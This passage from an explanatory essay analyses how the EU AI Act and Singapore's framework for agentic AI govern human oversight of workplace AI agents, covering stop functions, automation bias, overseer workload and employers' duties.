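Most agents on task boards are general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), their classification would depend partly on how they are marketed. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material promotes them. The guidelines were still a draft in November, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

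An employer can also become a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a team leader might use a paragraph of standing instructions to set up performance-based allocation, even though the vendor clearly excluded it. The company could then have to meet duties written for software makers. The original vendor would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but under the 2026 amendments it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Employers should therefore read the vendor's exclusions before they let an agent assign work to people.

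### What the high-risk rules will require

From 2 December 2027, the support team's agent would have to meet the design requirements in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text. The provider must make it possible for the people overseeing the system, as appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
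- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

A button that only passes on a request to stop would not meet the last requirement. If the agent removes the owners of 80 tickets and the team leader stops it after it has reassigned 30, the other 50 are left without an owner. That is probably not a safe state for the customers waiting on them.

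The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that controls the input data must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, a team that judges everyone by how quickly they close tickets should check whether some people get harder ones. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

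The employer also has to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system. Workers will be able to complain to a regulator and obtain explanations of individual decisions, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For example, someone who keeps getting the least important tickets could ask why. Fines for breaking most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The higher ceiling of €35 million or 7%, which law firms often quote to employers, is for prohibited practices.

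Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. A support team that starts using such an agent in 2027 might therefore have no Article 26 duties until the vendor significantly redesigns it. Relying on this would be risky, because agents change often.

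### Effective oversight or a named overseer

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require more than naming an overseer, but they don't require anyone to prove that the oversight works. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires employers to choose suitable overseers and equip them. Neither article sets a share of errors that an overseer must catch or requires anyone to measure it. An employer could appoint a trained team leader with full authority to overrule the agent, and that person could still approve every assignment without reading it.

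The wording on automation bias has the same weakness. A tired reviewer can understand automation bias and still click "approve". Most professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and a short warning about over-reliance might not have stopped them.

The two articles don't cover all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Authority and a stop function give the overseer causal power, and training and information give them epistemic access. Support could help with self-control if it includes breaks and a reasonable workload. But neither article deals with the fourth condition, the overseer's intentions, which a bonus for closing tickets quickly could distort.

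The law can also be read more strictly. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimize risks, and under Article 26, overseers must have the "necessary" support. If that means whatever they need to reduce the risks, an employer who allows ten seconds per decision would be breaking the law. This seems the better reading, because otherwise "necessary" would mean very little. The Commission also looks beyond formal arrangements in its examples. In one, a ride-hailing platform has human oversight on paper, but in practice an algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change the result. However, that example concerns whether a system is high-risk, not how much oversight is enough. No court has had to decide this question because the duties don't apply yet.

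### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework specifically for AI agents in 2026. It is guidance and doesn't create legal duties. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework's four parts in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Organizations should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their autonomy, tools and data; make people "meaningfully accountable"; test and control agents throughout their use; and help end users act responsibly.

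To support human accountability, the framework recommends defining approval gates, which are significant checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA's warning that agents increase automation bias, which makes accountability harder. Limiting the gates to significant checkpoints matters because approval fatigue would add to the problem if an agent had to ask about every action.

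The part on end users covers people like Hannah, who work with an agent that someone else may have set up. According to a Mondaq guide, organizations should tell users what the agent may do, how it handles data and what the users themselves are responsible for. Organizations should also disclose when people are dealing with an agent and name a human who can help with problems. The colleague who started six agents by tidying the board had none of this information.

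Singapore's framework also recommends training staff so they keep their basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. The AI Act's literacy duty concerns people's ability to deal with AI, so it probably wouldn't require an employer to have a new marketer write a few briefs unaided. Singapore's advice better addresses Bainbridge's worry that later operators would never learn the job by hand.

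### Who carries the burden

These rules arguably burden the wrong people. The AI Act requires employers to assign oversight to individuals, and Singapore's framework refers to users' responsibility. An employer could send Hannah on a course, name her as the overseer of forty tasks and give her only an hour to check them. If a wrong price then reaches a customer, the employer can point to her training and her name on the work item. She would be blamed even though she lacked the time to prevent the mistake, and perhaps even the right to stop the agent.

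The duties fall on employers. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the company must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so the company itself is in breach if it names someone who lacks them. Fines for breaching a deployer's duties fall on the deployer, which is normally the company. Singapore's framework gives users responsibility, but also recommends that the organization choose suitable tasks, limit the agent and decide where approval is necessary.

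This reply is convincing for the support team's agent once the high-risk rules apply, but much weaker for Hannah's briefs, because there the Act requires only measures to support her AI literacy. Her employer would not break Article 4 by giving her an agent and a course but no time to review the agent's work. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers better, so workers' representatives could negotiate a minimum review time or a right to refuse to supervise an agent.

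### What an employer should supply

The table separates what the AI Act requires from recommendations that go further. These recommendations come from Singapore's framework and the evidence on supervision in earlier sections.

| What to supply | Duty for any agent now | Duty for a high-risk system from December 2027 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Measures to support AI literacy | Overseers with the necessary training and competence | Practice with planted errors, and regular work without AI |
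| Information about the agent | No separate duty in Article 4 | Use according to the provider's instructions, and notice to affected workers | A page on what the agent can access, whose permissions it uses and whom to ask for help |
| Time for review | None stated | "Necessary support", with no number of minutes | Hours based on the number and difficulty of the checks |
| Authority to stop it | None stated | Authority for overseers and a working stop function | A tested stop procedure and a deputy during absences |
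| Records | None stated in Article 4 | Automatic logs for at least six months, if the employer controls them | A list of errors that people found after approval |

An employer can estimate the review time before the agent starts. Suppose the support agent assigns 120 tickets a week and the team leader needs three minutes to check each assignment against the data behind it. Checking them all would take six hours, and a leader with only one hour could check 20. If six of the 120 assignments are unfair, the leader would find an average of one a week, even with perfect judgment. The employer should give the leader more time or let the agent assign fewer tickets.

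Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If ticket assignments in January affect an appraisal in December, an employee who disputes the appraisal will need the January records. The Act requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, usually at least six months, so the employer should plan to keep them longer in this case. Data protection law may limit how long it can keep them. The employer should also ask the vendor which logs it can export, because it can't keep records that only the vendor controls.
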